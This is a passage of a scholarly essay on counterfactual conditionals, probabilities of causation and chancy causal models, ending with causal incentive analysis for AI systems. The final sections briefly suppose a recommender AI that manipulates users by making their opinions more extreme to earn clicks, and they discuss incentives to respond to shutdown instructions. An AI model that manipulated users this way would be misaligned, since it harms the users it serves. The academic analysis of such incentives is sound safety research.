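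David Lewis argued in 1973 that possible worlds can tie in how similar they are to ours. For example, if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might have been French or Italian, and nothing seems to favour either. On Lewis's account, "if A, would C" is true only if some world with A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A and without C. When the closest worlds with C and without C tie, "if A, would C" and "if A, would not C" are both false. So it is false that an untossed coin would have landed heads if tossed, and false that it would have landed tails, although it would have landed one way or the other.

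Stalnaker later allowed for ties by considering every way of breaking them. "It would have landed heads" is true on some ways and false on others, so he calls it indeterminate. But on each way, either that counterfactual or "It would have landed tails" is true, so conditional excluded middle survives. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), points out that Stalnaker and Lewis then agree that neither counterfactual is true. They still disagree because Lewis counts both as false.

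Ordinary speech gives some support to Stalnaker. Williams (2008), in *Defending Conditional Excluded Middle*, compares "No student would have passed if they had goofed off" with "Every student would have failed to pass if they had goofed off". The two sentences seem to mean the same thing, but the first only denies, of each student, that she would have passed, while the second asserts that she would not have. If the sentences are equivalent for any group, including a group of one, then denying that a student would have passed amounts to asserting that she would not have, and conditional excluded middle follows.

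### From "might" to "not would"

Lewis's best-known argument against the principle is short. Applied to the coin, it goes like this:

1. If someone had tossed the coin, it might have landed tails.
2. "If A, it might have been that not C" contradicts "if A, it would have been that C". (This premise is called duality.)
3. So it is false that the coin would have landed heads.
4. The coin might also have landed heads, so by the same reasoning it is false that it would have landed tails.
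5. So neither counterfactual is true, and conditional excluded middle fails.

Williams accepts that the coin might have landed tails but rejects duality. He grants that "it might have landed tails, but it would have landed heads" sounds terrible. But "I might miss the train, but I will catch it" sounds just as bad, and its two halves can't contradict each other. If they did, "I might miss it and I might not" would be a contradiction too. A better explanation is that a speaker shouldn't flatly assert something right after admitting it might be false. The clash disappears if the speaker expresses confidence instead, as in "I might have missed the train, but I believe I'd have made it".

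He also has a more direct objection. Suppose someone says on Tuesday that if she flipped the coin, it might land tails. On Wednesday she flips it and gets heads. Many logics of counterfactuals, including Lewis's, make "if A, would C" true whenever A and C both happen. "If I flipped it, it would land heads" was therefore true on Tuesday, and duality makes her remark about tails false. But her remark seems correct however the coin landed.

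Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking About Worlds*, argues that people's confidence in counterfactuals counts against duality and for Stalnaker's principle. Most people would put the probability that the coin would have landed heads at one half. If duality were true, they should put it at zero, because they are certain that it might have landed tails. Another option is to change the definition of a valid argument, which makes it possible to keep both conditional excluded middle and the clash between "might" and "would". Santorio, in *Conditional Excluded Middle in Informational Semantics*, works this out for conditionals about what is actually the case and thinks that it could extend to counterfactuals.

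The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to rescue Lewis's argument with a stricter reading of "might". On this reading, the coin might land tails if even an ideal observer who knew every fact up to the moment of the toss could not rule it out. Bennett claimed that a "would" counterfactual is true only if such an observer could rule out the alternative.

Williams tests this claim on the counterfactual "If someone had tossed a fair coin a billion times, at least one toss would have landed tails." The ideal observer could not know this, just as the holder of a lottery ticket cannot know from the odds alone that she will lose. So on Bennett's claim the counterfactual is false. But according to some interpretations of physics, a dropped plate also has a tiny chance of flying off sideways. "If I dropped this plate, it would fall to the floor" would then be false for the same reason, along with almost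 every other ordinary counterfactual. Williams thinks this is unacceptable, because philosophers use counterfactuals to explain causation, knowledge and much else.

### Are most counterfactuals false?

Hájek accepts this consequence. On his view, "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false, because there is a minute chance that the particles in my body would end up somewhere else. Any nonzero chance of another outcome, however small, makes the counterfactual false.

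Hájek argues that a very high chance is not enough to make a counterfactual true. His example is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.999999, in a hypothetical series of 100 million tosses. If that probability is high enough, then the coin would land heads on toss 1, and by the same reasoning on each of the others. Together, these counterfactuals imply that it would land heads every time. But the chance of that is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so the same rule also implies that it would not land heads every time. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a longer series brings the contradiction back.

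This refutes the rule that whatever is very likely would happen, but not conditional excluded middle. A defender of that principle can say that each of the 100 million tosses would have landed one way or the other, and that about 100 of them would probably have been tails, though nobody can say which. Hájek thinks this repeats the mistake in the second story, because nothing could make it true that one toss would have landed tails and another would not.

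People can accept this scepticism and still use counterfactuals. Hájek says that most of the ones we utter are false but appropriate to assert, and that we mistake their appropriateness for truth. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, he proposes replacing the most similar worlds with conditional chances. For example, it is true that the coin would have had a 50 per cent chance of landing heads.

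The problem would remain in a deterministic world. Dorothy Edgington, whom Hájek quotes, points out that even if the exact movement of the hand determines how a coin lands, "if you had tossed it" does not specify that movement. Similarly, "if she had not taken the drug" does not specify what the patient would have eaten that evening or how well she would have slept.

*A Direct Argument from Counterfactual Skepticism to Future Skepticism* objects that Hájek's principle, on which any chance of the contrary makes a "would" claim false, also implies that we know very little about the future. This is awkward for a sceptic who wants to be sceptical only about counterfactuals. As Hájek notes in another context, though, we can wait and see whether a prediction comes true, whereas a coin that is never tossed has no outcome to check.

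### What could make a counterfactual true?

One way to avoid scepticism is to say that there are facts about how chancy processes would have turned out, and that nothing more basic explains them. Stefánsson defends this view in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics* (2017). Nobody can observe these facts, so he also gives rules for when people may assert a counterfactual and when they know it. Hájek calls the view "counterfactism" and rejects it in *Contra counterfactism*, where he attributes versions of it to John Hawthorne and Moritz Schulz, among others.

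*Consequences of conditional excluded middle* argues that anyone who accepts the principle must also accept that two worlds could be the same in every particle and every law and differ only in whether an untossed coin would have landed heads. It argues that physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix all the others, would then be false, and it accepts both conclusions.

Theologians had this dispute much earlier. In the sixteenth century, Luis de Molina held that God knows what every free creature would do in every possible situation and uses this knowledge in planning the world. In 1977 Robert Adams raised what is called the grounding objection, that nothing makes claims about what free creatures would do true. In one of his examples, from the Bible, David is hiding in the town of Keilah and learns from God that Saul would besiege it if David stayed. David leaves, and the siege never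 happens. If Saul's choice would have been free, neither logic nor any prior cause made it certain. His character and intentions made it likely, but people can act out of character. Adams concluded that at most Saul would *probably* have besieged the town.

Alvin Plantinga replied that it is clearer that some such claims could be true than that every truth needs something to make it true. That is a fair reply to a general demand for grounds, but it is less convincing about the coin, where we have a specific reason to think there are no grounds, because the toss would have been a matter of chance. Conditional excluded middle alone would not help Molina either. If it is indeterminate which of the two counterfactuals is true, as Stalnaker holds, there is no answer for God to know. Lewis's account is even less favourable to Molina. *The Subjunctive Conditional Law of Excluded Middle* argues that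 the principle fails on Lewis's account, and notes that Plantinga was willing to allow that account.

### Giving counterfactuals a chance

Others focus on how likely a counterfactual is. Around 1980, Brian Skyrms proposed that our confidence in a counterfactual should match our estimate of the chance its consequent had, given its antecedent, before the outcome was settled. Schulz later defended a similar rule by treating a counterfactual as a claim about an arbitrarily chosen relevant world.

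Dorr (2024), in *Some theses about the chances of counterfactuals*, presents a version that he developed with Hawthorne. They accept conditional excluded middle and add that the chance of "if A, would C" equals the conditional chance of C given A. The counterfactual about heads is then either true or false, and its chance of being true is one half. Stalnaker proved in 1976 that the chances would be trivial if this equation held for every antecedent, so Dorr limits it to "vanilla" antecedents, roughly those about large-scale physical conditions.

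In Dorr's account, tiny physical differences settle how the untossed coin would have landed. The counterfactual is true in some worlds and false in others that look the same on a large scale. Our words don't determine which tiny differences count, so counterfactuals are very vague. But every way of making them precise gives the same chance.

The equation needs care when the antecedent is evidence about something else. Dorr's example is Jones, who is trapped at the top of a burning building and will soon have to jump or risk the stairs. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance of a net below, because the fire engine carrying it is stuck in traffic. Jones jumps 99 per cent of the time with a net and 1 per cent without, and he survives a jump only with a net. The chance that he survives, given that he jumps, is then about 92 per cent. But he probably wouldn't survive if he were to jump, because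 jumping doesn't bring the net. Dorr handles this by first fixing whether there is a net and then averaging over the two cases, which gives 10 per cent. In Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing, 92 per cent is the chance of survival given that we see Jones jump, and 10 per cent is the chance if we make him jump.

### Dawid's charge of fatalism

Philip Dawid objected that nobody can test counterfactuals directly. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000), he also objected to "fatalism", his name for the idea that a patient's response to each treatment is fixed before anyone treats her and that an experiment only reveals it.

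Dawid held that researchers don't need this idea to predict the effects of a treatment. A doctor who knows that 70 per cent of patients recover with the treatment and 50 per cent without it can work out the expected result of each option, whatever the value of q.

In one of the seven comments printed with the article, Pearl (2000) replied that "counterfactual" is a misnomer, because such statements carry as clear an empirical message as any scientific law. Ohm's law, for example, implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current. Nobody can pass two currents through the resistor at once, but anyone can change the current a moment later and check. This is a good defence of counterfactuals about things that stay the same between tests, but it doesn't help with q unless the patient's noise stays the same from one attack to the next.

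Other commentators, James Robins and Sander Greenland, had already shown in 1989 that potential responses don't require fatalism. In their model, each person has only probabilities of falling ill, one with the exposure and one without it. Average effects don't require fatalism either, since they never combine two responses of one patient. The objection is strongest against quantities like q and the probability of necessity. Dawid has continued to argue for an approach based on decisions, and in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2022) he writes that more than 20 years of advocacy have had disappointingly little effect.

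### What Bell's theorem rules out

Experiments in one area of physics bear on whether fixed responses exist. A source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Alice makes one of two measurements, A or A′, and Bob makes B or B′. Every result is +1 or −1.

Suppose that each pair of particles carries fixed answers to all four measurements, and consider these conditions:

- A and B agree.
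- A and B′ agree.
- A′ and B agree.
- A′ and B′ differ.

If all three "agree" conditions hold, then A′ equals B, B equals A, and A equals B′, so A′ and B′ can't differ. Fixed answers can therefore satisfy at most three of the four conditions. If Alice and Bob choose their measurements by coin flips, fixed answers will satisfy the condition for the chosen pair at most 75 per cent of the time on average. Quantum mechanics predicts up to about 85 per cent for suitably prepared particles. In 2015 a group in Delft, with detectors 1.3 kilometres apart, found that the condition held in 196 of 245 trials, or 80 per cent. Many other experiments have exceeded 75 per cent.

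The argument needs two assumptions besides fixed answers. Locality means that Alice's result doesn't depend on what Bob chooses to measure. Without it, A might have one value when Bob measures B and another when he measures B′. Free choice means that the choices are independent of the answers the particles carry. Without it, the pairs that Alice and Bob use to test one condition might be unlike the rest. The experiments rule out the combination, so each school of thought has to give something up:

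- Followers of David Bohm keep definite results and give up locality.
- Superdeterminists give up free choice.
- Many physicists deny that measurements nobody made have results.
- Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation deny that a measurement has a single result.

Denying fixed answers doesn't by itself explain the experiments. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation*, restate a theorem that Arthur Fine published in 1982. If the results are chancy, but the chances on each side depend only on the measurement made there and on something the particles share, the limit is exactly the same as with fixed answers. A structural causal model in which each choice affects only its own result, with shared noise behind the two results, must also obey the limit and so can't fit the data, though a model with an extra arrow from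 Bob's choice to Alice's result can.

Bell's theorem does not refute fixed responses in the patients of the 70/50 trial. Alice and Bob observe two responses together on each run, and the contradiction appears when someone tries to fit four such pairs into one table. Researchers in a trial observe only one response per patient, and two separate recovery rates always fit into one table. Here, every q from 0.2 to 0.5 gives such a table. But the theorem undermines one general reason for believing in fixed responses, the idea that every measurement nobody made would have had a definite result regardless of what happened far away. Someone who thinks patients have fixed responses therefore has to argue from facts about patients.

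### What becomes of q

If a patient's body determines how she would respond with and without treatment, these views largely agree that q is an ordinary unknown share between 0.2 and 0.5. They disagree if nothing inside her determines this and 70 and 50 per cent are each patient's own chances.

| View | The coin nobody tossed | q in the 70/50 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained facts (Stefánsson) | Would have landed one way, but nobody can know which | An unknown fact |
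| Chances of counterfactuals (Dorr) | Heads with a chance of one half | About 0.35 |
| Indeterminacy (Stalnaker) | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Scepticism (Hájek) | False that it would have landed heads, and false that it would have landed tails | No patient belongs to the group it counts |

On the sceptical view, it is false that a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without treatment, and also false that she would not have. She belongs to none of the four kinds of patient, so the table, whose shares add up to 100 per cent, doesn't apply. Lewis's account gives the same result when the closest worlds where she goes untreated include some where she recovers and some where she doesn't. For Dawid, researchers don't need q to predict what a treatment will do.

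The figure of 0.35 comes from a stronger form of Dorr's equation, which implies that a treated patient's recovery is no evidence about how she would have fared without treatment. The chance that she would have recovered anyway is still 50 per cent, so the two responses are independent and q is 0.7 × 0.5. If patients' chances differ, we have to calculate q for each group and average the results. With the gene from the earlier example, q is 0.41.

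This result depends on what we keep the same in the imagined case. If a coin has landed heads, we say that someone would have won if she had bet on heads. We keep the result of the toss because betting doesn't affect it. A structural causal model keeps all the noise the same in this way. If one number per patient decided both outcomes, as in Program 1 above, keeping it the same would give a q of 0.20. But if going without the treatment would have meant a new random draw, there is no such number to keep.

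## Causal models with irreducible chance

In a structural causal model, the noise fixes all of a patient's potential responses at once, so the model cannot describe a patient who would have faced a new random draw without the treatment. Beckers (2024) removes this restriction in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*. His equations can allow several values for the same setting of the causes, and the model does not determine which one occurs.

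In Beckers's example, a disease kills every untreated patient, while treated patients may live or die. One patient went untreated and died. A structural causal model must assign her a noise value under which treatment would certainly have saved her or certainly have failed. In the new model, she might have lived with treatment and she might have died. Neither "would have lived" nor "would have died" is true, so Beckers agrees with Lewis in rejecting conditional excluded middle.

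### Keeping what happened

Before imagining a change, Beckers updates the equations with what actually happened. If a treated patient recovered, he deletes "does not recover" from the values her equation allows under treatment. He leaves the values it allows without treatment unchanged, because she was treated. He calls the updated model the actualized refinement. In the imagined case, a variable keeps its actual value if its causes keep theirs, and its value is left to chance again only if its causes have changed.

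Suppose Alice flips a coin and it lands heads, and we ask how it would have landed if she had flipped it. In Beckers's logic, after the update, the answer is heads. In an earlier logic of the same kind, by Fausto Barbero, it might have landed tails, and Beckers objects that this describes a different flip. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023), which takes Barbero's side, suggests that the two logics deal with different counterfactuals. Beckers's seem closer to Lewis's, which concern worlds that differ from ours only in making the "if" part true. Barbero's also involve an outside intervention that makes it true, and it is less obvious that the coin would still land heads if someone forced Alice to flip it.

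### From chance to independence

The probabilistic version gives each allowed value a probability. Once an outcome occurs, its probability becomes 1 under the actual setting of the causes, and the probabilities under all other settings stay the same. Suppose treatment is the only cause of recovery in the 70/50 trial, and everything else is chance.

1. A treated patient recovers with probability 0.7. Whatever happens to her becomes her Y_1.
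2. She never went untreated, so the update leaves her probability of recovering without treatment at 0.5, whether or not she recovered with it.
3. For an untreated patient the roles are reversed. Her outcome becomes Y_0, and her probability of recovering with treatment stays at 0.7.
4. In both arms, the share of patients who would recover with treatment and not without it is 0.7 × 0.5.

The two potential responses are therefore independent, and q is 0.35. For a treated patient who recovered, the probability of necessity is 50 per cent. The trial alone was consistent with any value from 29 to 71 per cent.

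The answer changes if the model includes an intermediate step. In the earlier infection example, the treatment works only by clearing an infection, and the recovery rates are 70 per cent with treatment and 50 per cent without. A treated patient who cleared the infection might also have cleared it without treatment. In that case she would still have recovered, because the direct cause of her recovery would be the same. This possibility lowers the probability of necessity from 50 to about 44 per cent. The modeller therefore has to include the steps between treatment and outcome, as well as the background causes, to get the right answer.

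### Related accounts

Galhotra and Halpern reach the same numbers from a different starting point in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*. They treat each probability in a causal Bayesian network as the chance of a separate event, such as "recovers if treated" or "recovers if untreated", and assume that these events are all independent, including those for the same variable under different settings. They prove that every counterfactual then has a single probability. Without the assumption about different settings, some counterfactuals again have only a range of possible probabilities.

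Their formula for the probability of necessity averages the chance of not recovering without treatment over the settings of the other causes, weighting each setting by how common it is among treated patients who recovered. In the gene example, 64 per cent of these patients are carriers, who would have had an 80 per cent chance of not recovering without treatment. The rest would have had a 20 per cent chance, so the probability of necessity is about 59 per cent. If researchers have recorded every cause, they can calculate the probability of necessity from ordinary records without a trial.

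In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) proves that his semantics and Galhotra and Halpern's give the same values for all three probabilities of causation. He also shows that the ordinary noise model with independent responses gives these values. His proposal therefore selects one of the couplings consistent with a trial's results.

His 2024 and 2025 versions do differ on some unusual questions. One is how likely it is that an untreated patient in the 70/50 trial who did not recover would have recovered if treated and also would not have recovered if treated. The 2025 version gives zero. The 2024 version treats the two halves as separate draws and gives 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent, which is strange if the question is about a single imagined course of treatment.

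The idea of individual chances goes back at least to Robins and Greenland's 1989 model. The accounts above also need a rule for combining a person's two chances. They use multiplication, which treats the two outcomes as independent. Beckers notes that Dawid, who opposed counterfactuals, had suggested the same independence several times.

### Adding a hidden factor

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.5 is correct only if every patient has the same two chances. Let B be a patient's chance of recovering with treatment and C her chance without it. If hidden factors make these differ between patients, q is the average of B × (1 − C). Since the averages of B and C are 0.7 and 0.5, this comes to

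q = 0.35 − Cov(B, C),

where the covariance is positive if patients who do well with treatment also tend to do well without it. All the rows below fit the 70/50 trial, and in the two middle rows each group is half of the patients.

| What else affects recovery | Chances with and without treatment | q | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% and 50% for everyone | 0.35 | 50% |
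| A gene | 90% and 20%, or 50% and 80% | 0.41 | 59% |
| Severity of the illness | 90% and 70%, or 50% and 30% | 0.31 | 44% |
| A hidden number that decides both outcomes, as in Program 1 | 100% or 0% | 0.20 | 29% |

Severity is probably the most common hidden factor in medicine, and it usually lowers a patient's chances with or without treatment. It therefore pushes q below 0.35, so assuming independence does not give a neutral middle value.

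### Bounds when mechanisms are chancy

*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies what can be concluded when there are hidden factors and the remaining variation is real chance. Hidden factors can matter only through a patient's chance A of getting the treatment, her chance B of recovering with it, and her chance C of recovering without it. Given these three numbers, treatment and the two potential responses are independent. The probability of necessity is the average of A × B × (1 − C), divided by the share of people who were treated and recovered. The trial fixes the averages of B and C. The records fix the share of treated patients and the shares who recovered with and without treatment. A computer can then search for the joint distributions of A, B and C that fit these data and give the smallest and largest probability of necessity.

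They first show that chance alone doesn't narrow the range. If chancy mechanisms produce certain shares of the eight combinations of treatment, response with treatment and response without it, we can get the same shares from patients with fixed responses, using one type of patient for each combination. Conversely, fixed responses are chances of 0 and 1. The classical bounds therefore stay the same, and q in the 70/50 trial can still be anything from 0.2 to 0.5.

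But chancy models allow assumptions that would make no sense if responses were fixed. One is the margin condition, which says that no hidden factor makes an outcome certain or impossible. For example, everyone's chance of recovery might lie between 10 and 90 per cent, with or without treatment. Another, stochastic monotonicity, says that treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery, though a treated patient may still be unlucky. For the 70/50 trial, these assumptions give:

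| Assumption | q | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20–0.50 | 29–71% |
| Stochastic monotonicity | 0.20–0.39 | 29–55% |
| Margin of 10 points | 0.27–0.43 | 39–61% |
| Margin of 30 points | 0.35 | 50% |

The trial results are consistent with every margin up to 30 points. At 30 points, nobody's chance with treatment can exceed 70 per cent. Since 70 per cent is also the average, everyone's chance must equal it, and hidden differences between patients no longer affect q. The choice of margin therefore limits how much hidden factors can matter, and the trial results don't determine which margin is correct.

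A third assumption, soft exogeneity, limits how far hidden factors can move a patient's chance of being treated away from the average. A limit of zero means treatment is as good as random. The assumption helps when researchers have both a trial and records of patients whose treatment was chosen by physicians or by the patients themselves. If treatment was also random in the records, changing the limit does not change the range for q.

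### A treatment decision

Watson and Beckers apply this to a dispute about personalised medicine. Mueller and Pearl argue that doctors should consider the probabilities of benefit and harm as well as the average effect. Benefit means that the patient would recover with treatment but not without it, and harm is the reverse. Dawid and Senn reply that these probabilities are usually unknown, so a doctor should treat if the average effect is positive.

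In the trial at the centre of this debate, 49 per cent recover with treatment and 21 per cent without it. Watson and Beckers consider a cautious rule that favours treatment only if the probability of benefit is more than three times that of harm. With these recovery rates, the probability of harm must be below 14 per cent. The trial data alone allow a probability of up to 21 per cent, and adding invented records lowers this limit to 16 per cent, so the rule gives no answer. Assuming stochastic monotonicity lowers the limit to 11.5 per cent, so the rule favours treatment.

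They also point out that knowing the range of a probability can be enough to make a decision. Dawid and Senn had used a different set of records to show that the exact probability of harm remains unknown. But those records limit it to at most 12 per cent, which is low enough for the rule to recommend treatment.

The result in the first example, however, depends mostly on stochastic monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment makes nobody's prospects worse. A doctor worried about an allergy wants to know whether that is true. Any remaining harm is due to chance. At the upper limit of 11.5 per cent, all of it occurs in patients whose chances are the same with and without treatment. A useless treatment for an illness from which half of patients recover would "harm" 25 per cent of them in this sense (0.5 × 0.5). Watson and Beckers acknowledge that, with chancy mechanisms, almost every treatment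 has a positive probability of harm, so a rule designed for fixed responses is stricter than intended.

### Tests with known answers

To test the margin condition, Watson and Beckers fitted a model to records of 48,842 adults. The cause was having a bachelor's degree, the effect was earning more than $50,000, and age (over or under 45) influenced both. They then hid age. The largest margin that held in the fitted model was 0.122. Using it reduced the width of the range for the probability of necessity from 0.344 to 0.069, and the other two ranges also shrank by about 80 per cent.

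But the data were compatible with margins of up to about 0.159. A researcher who didn't know the truth could choose a margin that is too large, get a range that excludes the right answer, and find nothing in the data to reveal the error. Watson and Beckers add that even 0.122 is optimistic, because real people differ in more than whether they are over 45, and finer differences push some chances closer to 0 or 1.

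They tested soft exogeneity on a trial in Michigan that offered 1,249 unemployed people a place in a job-search programme and compared them with 552 others. The outcome was depressive symptoms, and the hidden factor was how depressed people were beforehand. Without assumptions, the ranges for necessity and sufficiency covered almost the whole interval from 0 to 1. Using the true limit on the hidden factor's influence, about 1.25 percentage points, narrowed the ranges by about 40 per cent.

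In 18 further simulated models, the margin condition narrowed the ranges by a median of about 45 per cent, and soft exogeneity narrowed them by a median of between 24 and 32 per cent. All the ranges contained the true value when the researchers used the true limits. They recommend choosing cautious limits or reporting how the range changes as the limit varies.

### Could a modeller know that no cause is missing?

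To get a single answer, a modeller has to claim causal completeness, meaning that the model leaves out no cause. Beckers (2024) calls this a very strong assumption that needs careful justification.

Beckers objects that the noise variables Pearl adds may not correspond to anything real. Suppose a marble rolls through one of three channels into one of three bins, and we record only whether it took the first channel. If it did, it lands in bin 1. If not, it lands in bin 2 or 3, and our record doesn't determine which. We could make the model deterministic by adding an independent noise variable that chooses between bins 2 and 3. But the variable would need a value even when the marble took the first channel, and nothing in the machine would correspond to that value. (This simplifies Beckers's example, which assumes that no description of the situation is finer than the channels.) A defender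 of Pearl can say that we should have recorded the channel. Beckers replies that nobody has a rule for choosing the right variables that doesn't presuppose the result.

A complete list of causes also isn't enough to make the potential responses independent. In a given case, only one potential response describes what happened, and Beckers calls the independence of the others an artefact of the representation, a formal tool for making them irrelevant. Someone who believes in unexplained counterfactual facts, as Stefánsson does, could accept that the list of causes is complete and still think that the two responses are not independent.

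Completeness has an advantage over a choice of noise model because evidence can count against completeness. If only treatment and chance affect recovery in the migraine version of the 70/50 trial, nothing measured beforehand should predict who recovers within an arm, and 42 per cent of patients who take the treatment for two attacks should recover from exactly one. Lasting differences between patients would lower that figure. No test of this kind can distinguish Gumbel noise from the interval method.

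Passing these tests doesn't establish completeness. Suppose a hidden number decides both potential responses, as in Program 1, and changes with each attack. If nobody can measure it in advance, the results look the same as if nothing were missing, but q is 0.20 instead of 0.35. Most treatments would fail the tests, because age and severity affect recovery from almost every illness. A doctor would have to adjust for such factors before using the independent answer, and could never be sure of having found them all.

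The claim is more plausible for systems that people have built, which Beckers considers an important class of cases where modellers can establish it. His examples include manufacturing processes and computer programs, among them language models. But someone who saved a program's random numbers could rerun it with one thing changed. Beckers regards the random number generator as an implementation detail that the causal model should ignore. This is reasonable for questions about the probabilities that the language model assigns to words. However, if the question is what this program would have written on this occasion, the random number is one of the causes, and a causal model that omits it is incomplete. With the interval method, for example, the same number would have selected the word under either version of the language model, so the two potential words are not independent.

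## Incentives that depend on the choice of model

Some researchers use counterfactuals to work out what an agent has an incentive to influence or respond to. Everitt and colleagues do this for AI systems, because designers would like to tell from a task's description whether a system trained on it will manipulate people or treat them unfairly. In one of their examples, a program recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The designers want it to match users' interests, but it might earn more by making users' opinions more extreme and their clicks easier to predict. The definitions of these incentives combine potential responses from different worlds, so for some tasks, whether an incentive exists depends on a coupling that no experiment reveals.

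### A model with one equation missing

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of variable: decisions, which the agent makes, utilities, which it tries to maximize, and variables that describe its surroundings. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent can observe that variable before deciding. In a simple version of the recommendation example, the graph is posts → opinions → clicks, with another arrow from posts to clicks because a post can attract clicks without changing anyone's mind.

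A structural causal influence model adds independent noise variables and an equation for every variable except the decision. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing, supplies the missing equation. With the policy in place, we have an ordinary Markovian structural causal model and can ask any counterfactual question about it. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Everitt and colleagues consider tasks with a single decision and define two new incentives:

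- A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to X. A policy responds to X if, for some values of the noise, the agent would have decided differently had someone set X to another value.
- There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, E[U_{X_d}] differs from E[U], given what the agent observes. Here d is an alternative decision, and U_{X_d} is the utility if the agent kept its own decision but X took the value it would have had under d.

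Designers may want a response incentive on some variables, such as an instruction to shut down, but not on others, such as a person's race. The instrumental control incentive isolates the part of the agent's gain or loss that comes from its effect on a variable X alone. It is a natural indirect effect, like the part of a knee replacement's benefit that comes through its effect on walking speed.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey 2024) revises these definitions so that both apply to sets of variables. In the response incentive, the imagined intervention can now replace X's equation with any other function of the same causes and noise, not only a constant. The graph contains an arrow from one variable to another only if the second variable's equation depends on the first. Carey grants that the definitions still rest on cross-world quantities, which experiments alone sometimes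 cannot settle.

### Pneumonia and antibiotics

In a variant of the earlier example of AZT, pneumonia and antibiotics, a program decides whether to give patients the drug (D = 1) or not (D = 0). Now 70 per cent of patients get pneumonia (W) with the drug and 50 per cent without it. As before, doctors give antibiotics (Z) to exactly the patients who have pneumonia, so Z always equals W. The program's utility is 0 if a patient has pneumonia and no antibiotics, and 1 otherwise. Does the program have an instrumental control incentive on antibiotics?

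Let q now be the share of patients who get pneumonia only with the drug. As in the 70/50 trial, q can be anything from 0.2 to 0.5, and the share who get pneumonia only without the drug is q − 0.2. Every experiment on the drug, pneumonia and antibiotics has the same result whatever q is.

Because antibiotics always match pneumonia, the utility is 1 whatever the program does, and every policy is optimal. We therefore have to check all of them. If the program never gives the drug, we imagine that patients get the antibiotics they would have had with it. This goes wrong for those who get pneumonia only without the drug. If the program always gives the drug, we imagine the antibiotics patients would have had without it, which goes wrong for those who get pneumonia only with the drug. The expected utilities in these imagined cases are:

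| Coupling of the two pneumonia responses | Never gives the drug | Always gives the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone (q = 0.20) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Independent (q = 0.35) | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Largest possible (q = 0.50) | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The actual utility is 1 in every row. If the coupling is monotone, the policy of never giving the drug loses nothing, so there is no instrumental control incentive. With any other coupling, both policies and every random mixture of them lose something, so there is an incentive.

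This calculation uses a different alternative decision d for each policy. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the framework, explicitly allows this, while the 2021 formula does not specify how to choose d. If all policies had to use the same d, no coupling would produce an incentive here, because a policy that always chooses d gives U_{Z_d} = U. The example works under either reading if giving the drug lowers the program's utility by 0.01. Never giving it is then the only optimal policy, giving it is the only alternative, and the incentive exists exactly when q is above 0.2.

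If the program instead earns an extra 0.01 for giving the drug, the only optimal policy is to always give it. An incentive then exists under every coupling, because at least 20 per cent of patients get pneumonia only with the drug. Experiments can show that the incentive exists, but its size could be anything from 0.2 to 0.5.

Under Carey's extension to sets, the program can, oddly, have an incentive to control antibiotics but none to control antibiotics and pneumonia jointly. If both take the values they would have had under the other decision, they match again and the utility is 1, so there is no incentive on the pair under any coupling. The ambiguity arises only when just one of them changes to its value under the other decision.

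### Who would have gone to which school

Everitt and colleagues illustrate response incentives with a program that predicts applicants' grades for a university. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects education and therefore grades. The program observes the student's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. Gender has no effect on grades in this example.

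An accurate program has to use the high school if students from one school do better than students from another. It has no need of gender. Suppose that there are two schools and that half of the students of each race attend each one. Here are two models that fit:

- In the noise model, a coin flip decides which school a student attends, and race has nothing to do with it.
- In the XOR model, race and a coin flip decide together, as treatment and U did in model B. Every student would have gone to the other school if her race had been different.

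An experimenter who could assign race at random would still find half of each group at each school in both models. The best prediction for each school is also the same in both. But if a student's race had been different, her prediction would always have changed in the XOR model and never in the noise model, so only the XOR model has a response incentive on race.

The difference matters for counterfactual fairness. A policy is counterfactually fair if, among people with the same race and observed characteristics, the distribution of decisions would not have changed had their race been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this standard if and only if race has a response incentive. The same prediction program is therefore fair in the noise model and unfair in the XOR model.

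Exact halves are a special case. If 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other attend the better school, some students must attend a different school in the imagined case, and the response incentive exists under every coupling. But the share of students whose prediction would change could be anything from 20 to 80 per cent. In general, an experiment can show that a policy responds to a variable if an intervention changes how often the agent makes each decision. If those frequencies stay the same, the policy may still respond, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

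### Behaviour does not reveal the incentive

To find an optimal policy, we need the expected utility of each possible decision, given what the agent observes. Each expected utility is a quantity from a single world, so models that agree on every intervention have the same optimal policies. No matter how long we watched the drug program, we could not tell whether it has an incentive to control antibiotics. Nor could we tell by experimenting on it, for example by putting it in a hospital where doctors never prescribe antibiotics.

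Examining the inside of the program would probably not help either. Carey cites a theorem by Richens and Everitt which implies that if an agent can achieve its goals under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned the causal structure of that environment. But the theorem concerns interventions and does not require the agent to have a view about q, and an agent could perform perfectly without one.

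The definitions are meant to predict what a capable agent will do without knowing how it works, and the part of the verdict that depends on the coupling makes no difference to any such prediction. We could consistently reply that an incentive belongs to the task and not to the agent, so it need not affect behaviour, but that fits badly with the purpose of the definitions.

### What the graph can rule out

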